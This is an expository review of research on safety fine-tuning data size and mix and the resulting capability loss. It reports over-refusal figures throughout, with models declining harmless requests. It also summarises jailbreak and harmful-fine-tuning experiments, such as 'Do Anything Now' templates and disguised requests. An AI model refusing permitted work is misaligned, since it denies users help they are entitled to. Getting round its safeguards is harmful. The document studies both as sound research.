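# How the size and mix of safety fine-tuning data affect a language model's general capability

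## What safety fine-tuning does and what it can cost

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model how to respond to harmful or sensitive requests, most often by refusing them. A language model is a program that predicts text, and it gets most of its abilities from pretraining on very large amounts of writing. After pretraining alone, a model will continue almost any text, including instructions for burglary. Developers therefore train it again on a far smaller set of examples that show the behavior they want. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Other abilities, such as French and arithmetic, depend on the same weights, so the training can also make the model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Researchers have been trying to measure how large this damage is and how much it depends on what the dataset contains.

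### Training on example responses

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each training example pairs a prompt with a target response, and training makes that response more probable. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt x and a target response with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the loss (the number that training lowers) is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

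where each p is the model's probability for a token, given everything that comes before it. Suppose the target response begins with "Sorry" and the model's probability for that token is 0.02. The token then adds 3.9 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it would add only 0.1. The training program works out which small change in each weight would lower the loss on a batch of examples, and makes that change. One such step is an update, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

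The formula has no term for harm and applies the same calculation to every example, so an example counts as a safety example only because of its content. A typical safety example might pair the prompt "Explain how to get into my neighbor's flat while she is away" with a target response that declines and suggests calling the neighbor. A benign lookalike is a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as "How do I kill a program that has frozen my laptop?", and its target response gives the steps. General data has no safety purpose. For example, it might pair a request to summarize a paragraph about the Suez Canal with a two-sentence summary.

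Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built one of the early public datasets of this sort for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They drew 2,000 questions at random from a collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses, most of them refusals. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide, and the response was an apology with a reminder about the law. For general data, they took 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers.

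### Lost, withheld and less useful

A model that does worse after such training may have suffered any of three harms, which papers often report under one name.

Safety fine-tuning may remove an ability entirely, so that a model that translated French well before the training can no longer do so, however the request is worded. The usual explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new material loses skill at the old because both depend on the same weights. The formula above shows how this can happen, because it contains only the responses in the fine-tuning set. If that set has no French in it, a change to some weight that makes a refusal more likely and French grammar a little worse is counted only as a gain.

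Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can hide an ability that a model still has. An experiment by Bianchi and colleagues shows that it can occur with almost no forgetting. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on the 20,000 general examples, with and without safety examples. Adding 2,000 safety examples moved accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, from 77.16% to 77.09%, and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 79.65% to 79.33%. But the same model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". The usual scoring of BoolQ and PIQA compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so the model cannot refuse, and a flat score is weak evidence about how it responds to users.

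Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less useful without making them false. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved before it described the likely outcomes. The researchers suspected that the model had picked up this habit because they had asked the people who rated responses to reward signs of uncertainty.

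A developer who confuses these harms is likely to choose the wrong remedy. Adding general data is a natural remedy for forgetting, but it is much less clear that it prevents over-refusal. The LLaMA model that refused the photo question had trained on ten general examples for every safety example. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the dataset had too few harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

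### The alignment tax

These losses are commonly called an *alignment tax*, a term from a wider debate about whether a safe AI system must be a weaker one. Wiktionary's entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its broad sense, the tax is everything given up to align a system. The entry on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place, includes developers' time and computing power along with lost performance. The same entry gives "safety tax" as a synonym. Much of the work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, uses that phrase, and researchers have found large losses in these models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses it as a section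 heading.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates lost performance from the expense of development and the delay before release. Experiments on safety data almost always concern performance. Leike proposed measuring this performance tax by the extra compute needed to make up for the loss. For example, if the aligned model needs two attempts at every task to match the unaligned one, the tax is 100%, because the compute doubles. This measure suits weakened abilities better than over-refusal, since further attempts may only produce further refusals, although Leike did count the refusal of legitimate uses as part of the tax.

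Early measurements had little to do with refusals. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured what a model loses when it is prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and when it is trained to reproduce the prompt's effect without the prompt. Later authors often cite the benchmark losses reported by Ouyang and colleagues, who first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human contractors' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained a second model on people's rankings of responses, used it to score GPT-3's output, and used an algorithm called PPO to push GPT-3 toward higher scores. In another variant, they also mixed in some of the original pretraining text. The benchmark scores for the largest model, with 175 billion weights, were as follows.

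| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, no examples in the prompt | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

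DROP and SQuADv2 are reading tests scored by overlap with the words of the correct answer, and translation is scored by overlap with a reference translation. A lower score on these tests doesn't necessarily mean that the model has forgotten a skill. On DROP, the score fell by almost 12 points after SFT, but with a few solved examples in the prompt the fine-tuned model did as well as the original, so it could still read the passages. It probably scored lower without examples because contractors' demonstrations had taught it to give longer answers, which lower the overlap score. The losses after PPO are harder to explain this way, because they persist with examples in the prompt on all three tests.

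Ouyang and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by penalizing the model more heavily for moving away from the original GPT-3. On their smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the default did not restore the reading scores, but training on pretraining text did. This would be expected if the model had forgotten the old material and needed to practice it again. The result is not evidence about refusals, however, because the researchers put helpfulness first during training even when a request was potentially harmful, and the resulting models mostly did what users asked, even when it was harmful.

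In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked capability loss during human-feedback training on a dataset that rewarded both harmlessness and helpfulness. As OpenLLaMA-3B's reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension steadily worsened, while its common-sense question answering improved at first and later declined. They call the tax "inherently a catastrophic forgetting issue", but they assumed this more than they showed it, since benchmark scores alone cannot show whether a model has lost an ability or is withholding it. Their best remedy was to average the weights from before and after the training. Replaying pretraining text did worse on two of three benchmarks, probably because even a generous amount covered only about 0.01% of the original data.

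Alignment training does not always reduce a model's general capability. *CONGRAD* (2025), a paper on multilingual preference training, describes this loss, known as the alignment tax, as forgotten knowledge, yet the model in its experiments scored slightly higher after training on two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

It is unclear how much of this applies to supervised safety tuning, where the target responses are fixed in advance and the model has no reward to keep maximizing. The method that Lin and colleagues mainly used is similar to supervised tuning, though, because in each round the model wrote several responses to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned on that one. The difference in baselines is more serious. Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with raw GPT-3, so the losses they measured include the effect of learning to follow instructions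 at all. Bianchi and colleagues compared models trained on the same general data with and without safety examples, and only a comparison of that kind isolates the safety examples' effect on capability.

All these authors measure the tax as a difference between scores. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, set out to define it in a way that would allow a prediction before any training begins. Inside a model, a text takes the form of a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction v in this space, that each capability has a direction too, and that alignment training is a push of limited length B. The tax rate is

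τ = ‖P_C v‖²

which is the squared length of the part of v that lies within the space C spanned by the capability directions, where v itself has length 1. With a single capability, τ is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. At a right angle τ is 0, and safety is free. At 120 degrees τ is 0.25. A full push toward safety then lowers the capability by half of B, while a push that leaves the capability untouched still achieves √(1 − 0.25), or 87%, of the safety gain.

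An angle of 60 degrees also gives a τ of 0.25, but under the same equations a push toward safety then raises capability. Because τ is squared, it measures how entangled safety and capability are but not whether the entanglement helps or harms capability. Young ran no new experiments, and says that earlier findings fit the theory without confirming it. The theory also holds only for small changes, and a single safety direction may be too coarse to distinguish chemistry homework from the synthesis of something dangerous, which is the kind of distinction that over-refusing models get wrong. Most importantly, the theory does not predict the size or direction of the push that a given dataset produces. Finding that out requires training models on different datasets and comparing them.

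### Count, share and updates

"More safety data" can mean more safety examples, a larger share of safety examples in the fine-tuning set, or more training updates. The number of updates is the total number of fine-tuning examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size.

If 1,000 safety examples are mixed with 20,000 general ones, they make up 4.8% of the fine-tuning set; used alone, they make up 100%. With the settings of Bianchi and colleagues, four epochs and batches of 128, the mixed set yields about 656 updates, with an average of six safety examples per batch. The safety-only set yields 31 updates, all on safety examples. Matching the number of updates would take 84 passes through the 1,000 safety examples, so the two runs would then differ in how often examples are repeated. Either way, the runs differ in more than their share of safety data. Refusals also tend to be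 short, so 4.8% of the examples may be a good deal less than 4.8% of the tokens that enter the loss.

Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to a fixed set of 20,000 other examples. As the number of safety examples rose twentyfold, their share of the data rose from 0.5% to 9.1%, while a full training run grew only from about 628 updates to 688. Their best-known finding is that a few hundred safety examples can be enough, but the experiment does not show whether this depends on the number of safety examples or on their share of the data, which was roughly 3%.

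## How many safety examples are enough

Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples could be enough for plain requests, in which the user states the harmful aim directly, such as by asking for a list of ways to make money while breaking the law. They read 50 responses to such prompts from a LLaMA 7B model trained on general data alone and judged 44 of them unsafe. They then trained separate models with 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 safety examples, and used a scoring model to rate the harmfulness of their responses from 0 to 4. The average score began to fall with the first 100 examples, and was 1.22 on malicious instructions at 500. The researchers concluded that 500 to 1,000 examples were enough for a substantial reduction. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, another open model, showed similar patterns.

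The scoring model was trained only on attempts to provoke harmful answers, and it also rated helpful answers to harmless instructions as harmful, so it may have favored refusals of any kind. The researchers retrained it with helpful examples included and found the same safety pattern. OpenAI's moderation system gave similar results.

Capability scores showed no trend with the number of safety examples. BoolQ and PIQA scores changed as little at the smaller sizes as at 2,000 examples, and OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, stayed between 34.2% and 35.2%, against 34.8% without safety examples. AlpacaEval, in which ChatGPT compares a model's written answers with those of an older OpenAI model, is more informative because the model can refuse to answer. LLaMA 7B won 30.2% of comparisons without safety examples and between 30.8% and 34.2% with them. On 300 prompts, differences of that size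 may be due to chance, but a large loss would have been visible. The only damage appeared on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, which the model refused more often as the number of safety examples rose.

Two features of the design may have limited the loss of general capability. The training data always had at least ten general examples for every safety example, and the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small added update. They also used no more than 2,000 safety examples, although they were certain that some larger amount would compromise a model's behavior.

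### From 2,000 to 60,000

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used up to thirty times as many safety examples. It introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses. Many of the prompts disguise the real request with a story, a role or some other framing. In one example, the user asks the AI to fill in a patient's private therapy records, supposedly for a memory-recovery project. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 150,000 general examples together with 2,000 to 60,000 from WildJailbreak.

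These counts are not directly comparable with those of Bianchi and colleagues, because only half of each WildJailbreak sample consisted of harmful requests. The other half were benign lookalikes, both plain and disguised, so a sample of 2,000 held about 1,000 safety examples. The table gives selected results as percentages. The first, second and fourth columns of results show attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

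| WildJailbreak examples | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful | Disguised harmless, refused | "Do Anything Now" attacks | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2 | 72.5 | 0.4 | 74.7 | 49.2 | 26.0 | 43.1 |
| 2,000 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 33.7 | 48.6 | 30.5 | 41.8 |
| 4,000 | 7.5 | 11.1 | 4.4 | 33.0 | 49.0 | 28.5 | 43.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 24.7 | 48.8 | 28.0 | 43.1 |
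| 20,000 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 48.9 | 32.0 | 43.6 |
| 40,000 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 12.3 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| 60,000 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 14.3 | 48.7 | 32.5 | 40.8 |

Most of the improvement on plain requests came with the first 2,000 examples. But the researchers concluded that robust safety (more than 95% satisfactory behavior) took far more, up to 60,000. Their measure averages the share of harmful requests the model didn't fulfill and the share of harmless requests it answered. On disguised requests, it was 90.9% with 2,000 examples, 95.2% with 10,000 and 97.3% with 60,000, so 10,000 examples were enough to pass 95% on this test.

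That test is relatively easy for these models because the researchers generated its prompts with the same tool as the training data. A better check is the set of "Do Anything Now" attacks, which combine harmful requests with templates that people wrote to get chatbots to break their rules. With 10,000 examples, a quarter of these attacks still succeeded. The rate halved by 40,000 examples and then stopped improving. Large amounts of data thus seem to help most against attacks that look unlike the training examples.

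The loss in capability was small. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, moved by less than a point. GSM8K, a set of school math problems, went up, but probably by chance. Its scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of only 200 problems, and a sample that small has a margin of error of several points. Only BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, might show a real loss. It ended 2.3 points down, and in a second series, with 300,000 general examples and up to 200,000 from WildJailbreak, it fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. It was the only test to lose more than two points at the largest size in both series, though neither decline was steady.

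Over-refusal did not grow with the amount of WildJailbreak data either. XSTest contains 250 plain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model refused 7.2% of them when trained without WildJailbreak data, and between 6.8% and 8.8% with every amount tested. Bianchi and colleagues found heavy over-refusal on a smaller early version of XSTest. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

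### Ten examples

Xie, Huang and colleagues later took the opposite approach in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They sampled just ten examples from each of three public safety datasets and fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, separately on each sample. They compared the results with models trained on the full datasets of about 1,000 examples each. The safety column below averages three tests, one of which uses disguised requests from WildJailbreak. The last column shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

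| Training data | Examples | Safe responses (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 0 | 38.3 | 0.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3 | 48.2 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | 69.8 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4 | 50.8 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4 | 56.2 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4 | 18.8 |

Ten examples produced most of the gain in safety, even on the disguised requests, where the three models responded safely to between 86% and 98%. But the models also refused about half or more of the harmless prompts. A model that refused everything would have a perfect safety score, so the two columns have to be read together.

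In the R1-ACT rows, adding the other 949 examples to the small sample of ten raised the safety score by ten points and cut over-refusal by two thirds, so the model learned something about when to refuse from the additional data. All ten examples in the small sample were harmful requests, whereas the full dataset includes 100 harmless requests, each with a chain of reasoning that finds the request harmless and goes on to answer it. With DirectRefusal, in which every response follows the same refusing template, using a hundred times as many examples did not change over-refusal.

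Xie and colleagues do not report reasoning scores for the ten-example models, so it is unknown whether these models kept their mathematical ability. They may well have lost less of it than the other models, since reasoning accuracy fell in a separate experiment as the number of DirectRefusal examples rose from 100 to 600.

### One thousand examples

The starting model, s1.1-7B, is a version of Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with further training on long chains of reasoning. On the same three safety tests, the original chat model gave safe responses 82.8% of the time. The ten examples may therefore have restored caution that the reasoning training had suppressed, which is a different task from making a model cautious for the first time.

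In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 3.1 8B model with no earlier safety training and fine-tuned it on Alpaca's everyday instructions, then on 600 to 1,800 safety examples with no general data mixed in. The share of unsafe responses was 2.75% with 600 examples, 1.85% with 800, 1.00% with 1,000 and 0.70% with 1,800. They concluded that the model had essentially converged after about 1,000 examples.

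On their 2,000 test prompts, these rates correspond to 55 unsafe responses at 600 examples, 20 at 1,000 and 14 at 1,800. The last 800 examples therefore reduced the number of unsafe responses by only six. This small reduction may reflect the test as much as the data, because the test and training prompts both came from the TRIDENT-Edge dataset and the model had almost no errors left to correct. Training on the largest set also took three times as many updates as training on the smallest, so some of the early gain could have come from longer training.

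Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0% throughout the sweep, whereas Bianchi and colleagues saw it rise. The learning rate may explain the difference. Li and colleagues had searched for training settings that balanced safety against over-refusal, and chose a very low learning rate, so each update changed the weights very little. When they trained the same model on 2,400 TRIDENT-Edge examples at ten times that rate, it refused 56.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. That figure comes from a different test and is not strictly comparable with those from the sweep, but the gap is large enough to rule out treating 12% as the normal over-refusal rate after training on a thousand safety examples.

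Li and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B without any general data. Training on 2,400 examples, half of them benign lookalikes, lowered MMLU from 68.4% to 66.9% and GSM8K from 85.7% to 83.8%. Training on TRIDENT-Edge, which has about 19,000 examples, lowered the scores to 66.3% and 83.8%. The larger dataset reduced capability only slightly more, so the loss was far from proportional to the number of examples.

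### Why the numbers differ

The number of safety examples a model needs depends on its earlier training and on which requests it must refuse or answer. Ten examples were enough to make a formerly cautious model refuse harmful requests again, if refusing harmless ones too is acceptable. About a thousand were enough for a model with no safety training to refuse plainly harmful requests and others similar to its training data. Larger numbers, such as sixty thousand, apply when a model must also refuse harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and still answer harmless ones.

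Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the number of safety examples needed depends on the starting model. They trained each of two models on a random 2,400 examples from WildJailbreak and, separately, on all 262,000, with the same settings. For the Llama model without safety training, the larger set raised the average share of safe responses across six test sets from 82.3% to 89.3%. On one set of disguised requests, unsafe responses fell from 33.1% to 14.9%. For Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a newer model from Alibaba, the average share of safe responses barely changed, from 89.8% to 89.9%, and unsafe responses to the same disguised requests rose slightly. Qwen may have gained less because newer pretraining text already contains many examples of chatbots refusing harmful requests, but the experiment did not test this.

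Adding more plain safety examples does not help a model refuse disguised harmful requests. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model trained on 60,000 plain examples answered only 0.6% of plain harmful requests but 57% of disguised ones.

The number of safety examples also has a limited effect on over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on refusal statements with models trained only on rationales, which explain the reason for refusing. At all four sizes tested (256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples), the models trained only on rationales refused fewer harmless requests.

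Some effects that appear to come from the number of safety examples really come from their share of the training mix. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers raised the number of harmful prompts used to build refusals from 50 to 465, which gave them 1,539 refusal examples. They left the amount of general data unchanged, so its share fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. When they restored the proportion, most of the over-refusal disappeared. But share cannot be the whole explanation, because over-refusal also rose in the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, where general data never fell below 90% of the mix.

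### Does safety training only activate existing knowledge?

Xie and colleagues take their ten-example result to suggest that safety training works mainly by activating knowledge the model already has. Li and colleagues similarly write that models learn what harmful content looks like during pretraining. If so, a few examples should be enough to connect that knowledge to refusing, and large safety datasets are mostly redundant.

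Even a model without safety training seems to have some of the knowledge it needs to respond safely. Bianchi and colleagues turned hateful instructions into questions beginning "Do you think that". The LLaMA model trained on general data alone usually answered these questions safely by disagreeing with the hateful claim, but it complied when told to write an argument for the same claim. It could evidently produce the disapproving view and lacked only the tendency to refuse on that basis. However, disagreeing with a bigoted statement is easier than recognizing a dangerous technical request, so this result shows only part of the knowledge that a safe model needs.

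In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single safety example could restore a model's refusals after harmful fine-tuning. They started with chat models that already refused most harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained the model for ten epochs on one example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. The rate dropped to zero. One refusal about computer security cannot have taught the model to recognize the many other kinds of harm in the test, so that ability must have survived the harmful training.

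The results for two other models are similar. Mistral 7B began at 23.6%, rose to 98.5% after the attack and fell to 16.4% after the repair. Qwen2.5 7B began at 12.1%, rose to 98.8% and fell to 10.0%. Each model ended somewhat below its starting rate, and the model that was least safe before the attack was still the least safe after the repair. This would be expected if the example mostly revived earlier training. The repair also had almost no effect on capability. In a version of the experiment with Llama 2 and a database-query task, MMLU was 45.78% before the repair and 45.76% after it.

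Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples could raise the attack success rate of a safety-trained model from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They also translated the model's intermediate state after each processing layer into the words it favored. After the fine-tuning, support for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but support for compliance words grew earlier and ended higher. They infer that the model still recognizes harm, but that the fine-tuning has disrupted the last step, which turns that recognition into a refusal.

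They also found that a fixed refusal-style prefix could halve the attack success rate without changing the weights. This is weaker evidence, since text that opens like a refusal tends to continue like one, regardless of what the model has learned about harm.

All the evidence from Zhang, Guo and their colleagues comes from models that had already been through safety training. It shows that such training is easy to suppress and revive, but not that pretraining alone supplies the knowledge. Testing that would require training a model with no earlier safety training on ten examples, and the two experiments on such models started at 100 examples (Bianchi and colleagues) and 600 (Li and colleagues). Their results are compatible with activation, because even a thousand examples cover only a small part of the harmful requests a model may receive, but they are equally compatible with ordinary learning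 from varied examples.

Over-refusal and the results on disguised requests are also hard to explain if safety training *only* activates knowledge. A model that simply gained access to a sound understanding of harm would refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The ten-example models refused about half or more of the harmless XSTest prompts, so the training activated something closer to a readiness to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. If plain examples activated a general ability to recognize harm, they should also have protected the Llama 2 model against disguised requests far better than they did.

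A defender of the claim could reply that the model also contains the finer distinctions, but that each needs its own examples to activate it. If so, the claim no longer predicts that any particular number of examples, such as ten, will be enough.

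## How much general data to mix in

A model that trains only on safety examples gets no credit in the loss for keeping its other abilities. Developers therefore usually mix in general data, and they have to decide how much. If s is the safety share, the average loss over a mixed dataset is

L = s · L_safe + (1 − s) · L_gen

where L_safe is the average loss on the safety examples and L_gen is the average loss on the general ones. The share acts as a weight. Suppose that some change to the model would lower L_safe by 0.10 and raise L_gen by 0.02. If half the examples are safety examples, the change lowers the total loss by 0.04, and training tends to make it. If only a tenth are, the same change raises the total by 0.008, and training tends to avoid it.

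When a training program averages the loss over tokens, safety examples can have a much smaller weight than their share of the dataset, because refusals tend to be short. If a typical refusal has 40 tokens and a typical general answer has 200, a dataset with 25% safety examples gives the safety loss a weight of about 6%. Two experiments with the same share of safety examples can therefore weight safety quite differently.

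### When the two losses conflict

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyzed an equivalent objective, L_task + λ · L_safe. Dividing the mixed loss above by 1 − s gives this form, with λ = s/(1 − s), the ratio of safety examples to general ones. They considered a later stage of development, in which a developer takes a model that already has safety training, tunes it for a task such as coding, and adds safety data so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests, but the trade-off is between the same two losses.

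Their main result on capability concerns the gap G between the model's loss on the task data and the lowest loss that any model could reach there. For a model that minimizes the objective,

G ≤ λ · Σ q(x) · KL(x)

The sum runs over the prompts x that occur in both datasets, and q(x) is the frequency of x in the safety data. KL(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the safety data's responses to x differ from the task data's. If the two datasets have no prompts in common, the sum is zero and the safety data doesn't reduce task performance, however large λ is. If both contain "How do I kill a process?", and the response is a refusal in the safety data but gives the command in the task data, no model can fit both. The larger λ is, the more likely the model is to refuse.

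To test this, they first trained the Llama 2 7B base model on Orca, a set of varied instructions with answers by OpenAI's GPT-4. They then tuned it on other datasets while using Orca as the "safety" data, with λ between 0.1 and 0.9 (equivalent to shares of 9% to 47%). The capability gap was smallest after tuning on code requests, which look little like Orca's prompts, and larger after tuning on Alpaca, whose everyday instructions are much closer to Orca's. In each case, a higher λ preserved more of the earlier training but made the new task harder to learn.

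These experiments support the theorem's mathematics for two competing datasets, but Orca is not a collection of refusals. The theorem also leaves out forgetting, because it assumes the model can learn the right response to each prompt without affecting its responses to others. The formula does not include abilities that appear in neither dataset. The theorem is therefore most useful for understanding over-refusal, where the safety data and the general data train the model to respond in opposite ways to similar requests.

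### Early mixes

Meta tested the mix while developing the chat version of Llama 2 in 2023. Its researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and varied the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000. As the safety data grew, the model handled risky prompts far better and its average helpfulness score stayed flat. The researchers suspected that they already had enough helpfulness data to prevent a loss. They ran the test during the human-feedback stage, so the result doesn't apply directly to supervised fine-tuning.

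The researchers labeled each run by the percentage of the available safety data it used, not by the share of safety data in the training mix. The "100%" run had a safety share of only 10%, and the "10%" run had a share of about 1%. They therefore didn't test mixes in which a quarter or half of the examples were safety data. They also measured helpfulness with a reward model rather than with tests of knowledge or mathematics. Over-refusal rose with the amount of safety data. It stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but was much more common on 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

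Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared more extreme mixes in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. They fine-tuned Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, on three datasets in six languages, with safety shares of 0% (60,000 examples), 15% (35,457 examples) and 100% (5,457 examples). Because the datasets differed in both size and safety share, differences between the resulting models could come from either.

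With the 15% mix, SFT lowered the proportion of harmful responses from 31.3% to 13.6%. On open-ended prompts, GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers in 67% of comparisons and the original model's in 27%. The researchers concluded that the trade-off between safety and general performance is not necessarily inherent in language models. That conclusion needs some caution, because they reported general performance only for the 15% mix. The general data contained responses that GPT-4 had picked as the better of two, and training on these may have improved the model's answers more than the safety examples harmed them. A comparison with a model trained on the same general data without safety examples would have shown how the safety examples affected general performance.

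### Four thousand safety examples and a growing amount of general data

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied the mix more systematically. They combined about 4,000 safety examples with 4,000, 8,000, 12,000, 16,000 or 20,000 general examples, so the safety share ranged from 50% down to 17%. The safety examples came from SafeEdit-Train, which pairs harmful requests in 15 kinds of disguise with safe responses, mostly written by GPT-4. The general examples came from OpenOrca, a large public set of instructions with GPT-4's answers. They trained the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with full-parameter fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

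As the amount of general data rose, both models lost less capability and gained less safety. In the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, the number of safety examples and their share of the data rose together. Here the number stayed at 4,000 and safety still got worse, so the number of safety examples cannot be all that matters. However, a run with 20,000 general examples has three times as many updates as a run with 4,000, so the extra training, and not just the smaller share of safety data, may have affected the results.

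The researchers also tried different sources of general data. Mixing in LIMA, a small set of carefully written answers, gave the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of capability. OpenOrca gave the smallest loss and a smaller gain in safety than LIMA. But LIMA has only 1,030 examples, while the researchers drew 10,000 each from OpenOrca and UltraChat, a set of multi-turn conversations. Safety data therefore made up about 80% of the mix with LIMA and 29% with each of the others. In the first experiment, a higher share of safety data also increased safety and reduced capability, so the LIMA result may have little to do with the quality of its answers. The comparison between OpenOrca and UltraChat is fairer because those two mixes were the same size.

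The most detailed results compare safety-only training with a mix that is 25% safety data (4,000 safety examples and 12,000 from OpenOrca). The table covers the full-parameter runs, and its first column of results shows the attack success rate on disguised requests from WildJailbreak. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4o scores from 1 to 10. Scores on MATH-500 (competition problems), HumanEval (programming tasks) and MMLU are percentages of correct answers.

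| Model | Fine-tuning data | WildJailbreak attacks | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| | Safety only | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| | Mixed | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| | Safety only | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| | Mixed | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.4 | 42.0 | 64.6 |
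| Mistral 7B | None | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| | Safety only | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 39.0 |
| | Mixed | 29.35 | 5.83 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 29.55 | 8.17 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 81.2 |
| | Safety only | 0.10 | 7.07 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 71.6 |
| | Mixed | 14.50 | 7.24 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 81.2 |

Safety-only training stopped almost every attack, but at a high price. On MMLU, Llama and Mistral scored far below the 25% that guessing would give. A model that had merely forgotten the answers would still guess right a quarter of the time, so these models must often have failed to choose an option at all. The scoring counts such responses as wrong, including refusals, and when Mou and colleagues read the models' responses they found frequent refusals of harmless instructions. (LoRA on the same safety examples avoided most of the damage.)

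Mixing in general data restored MMLU scores but also let many attacks succeed again. For Llama, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose back to 15.3%, only three percentage points below its level before training. This somewhat overstates the harm from mixing, because some of the lost safety had come from refusing nearly everything. The harm also depended on the test. On two other collections of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 7B trained on the mixed data gave unsafe answers only about 2% of the time, compared with around 35% before training.

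### Does general data restore only the skills it contains?

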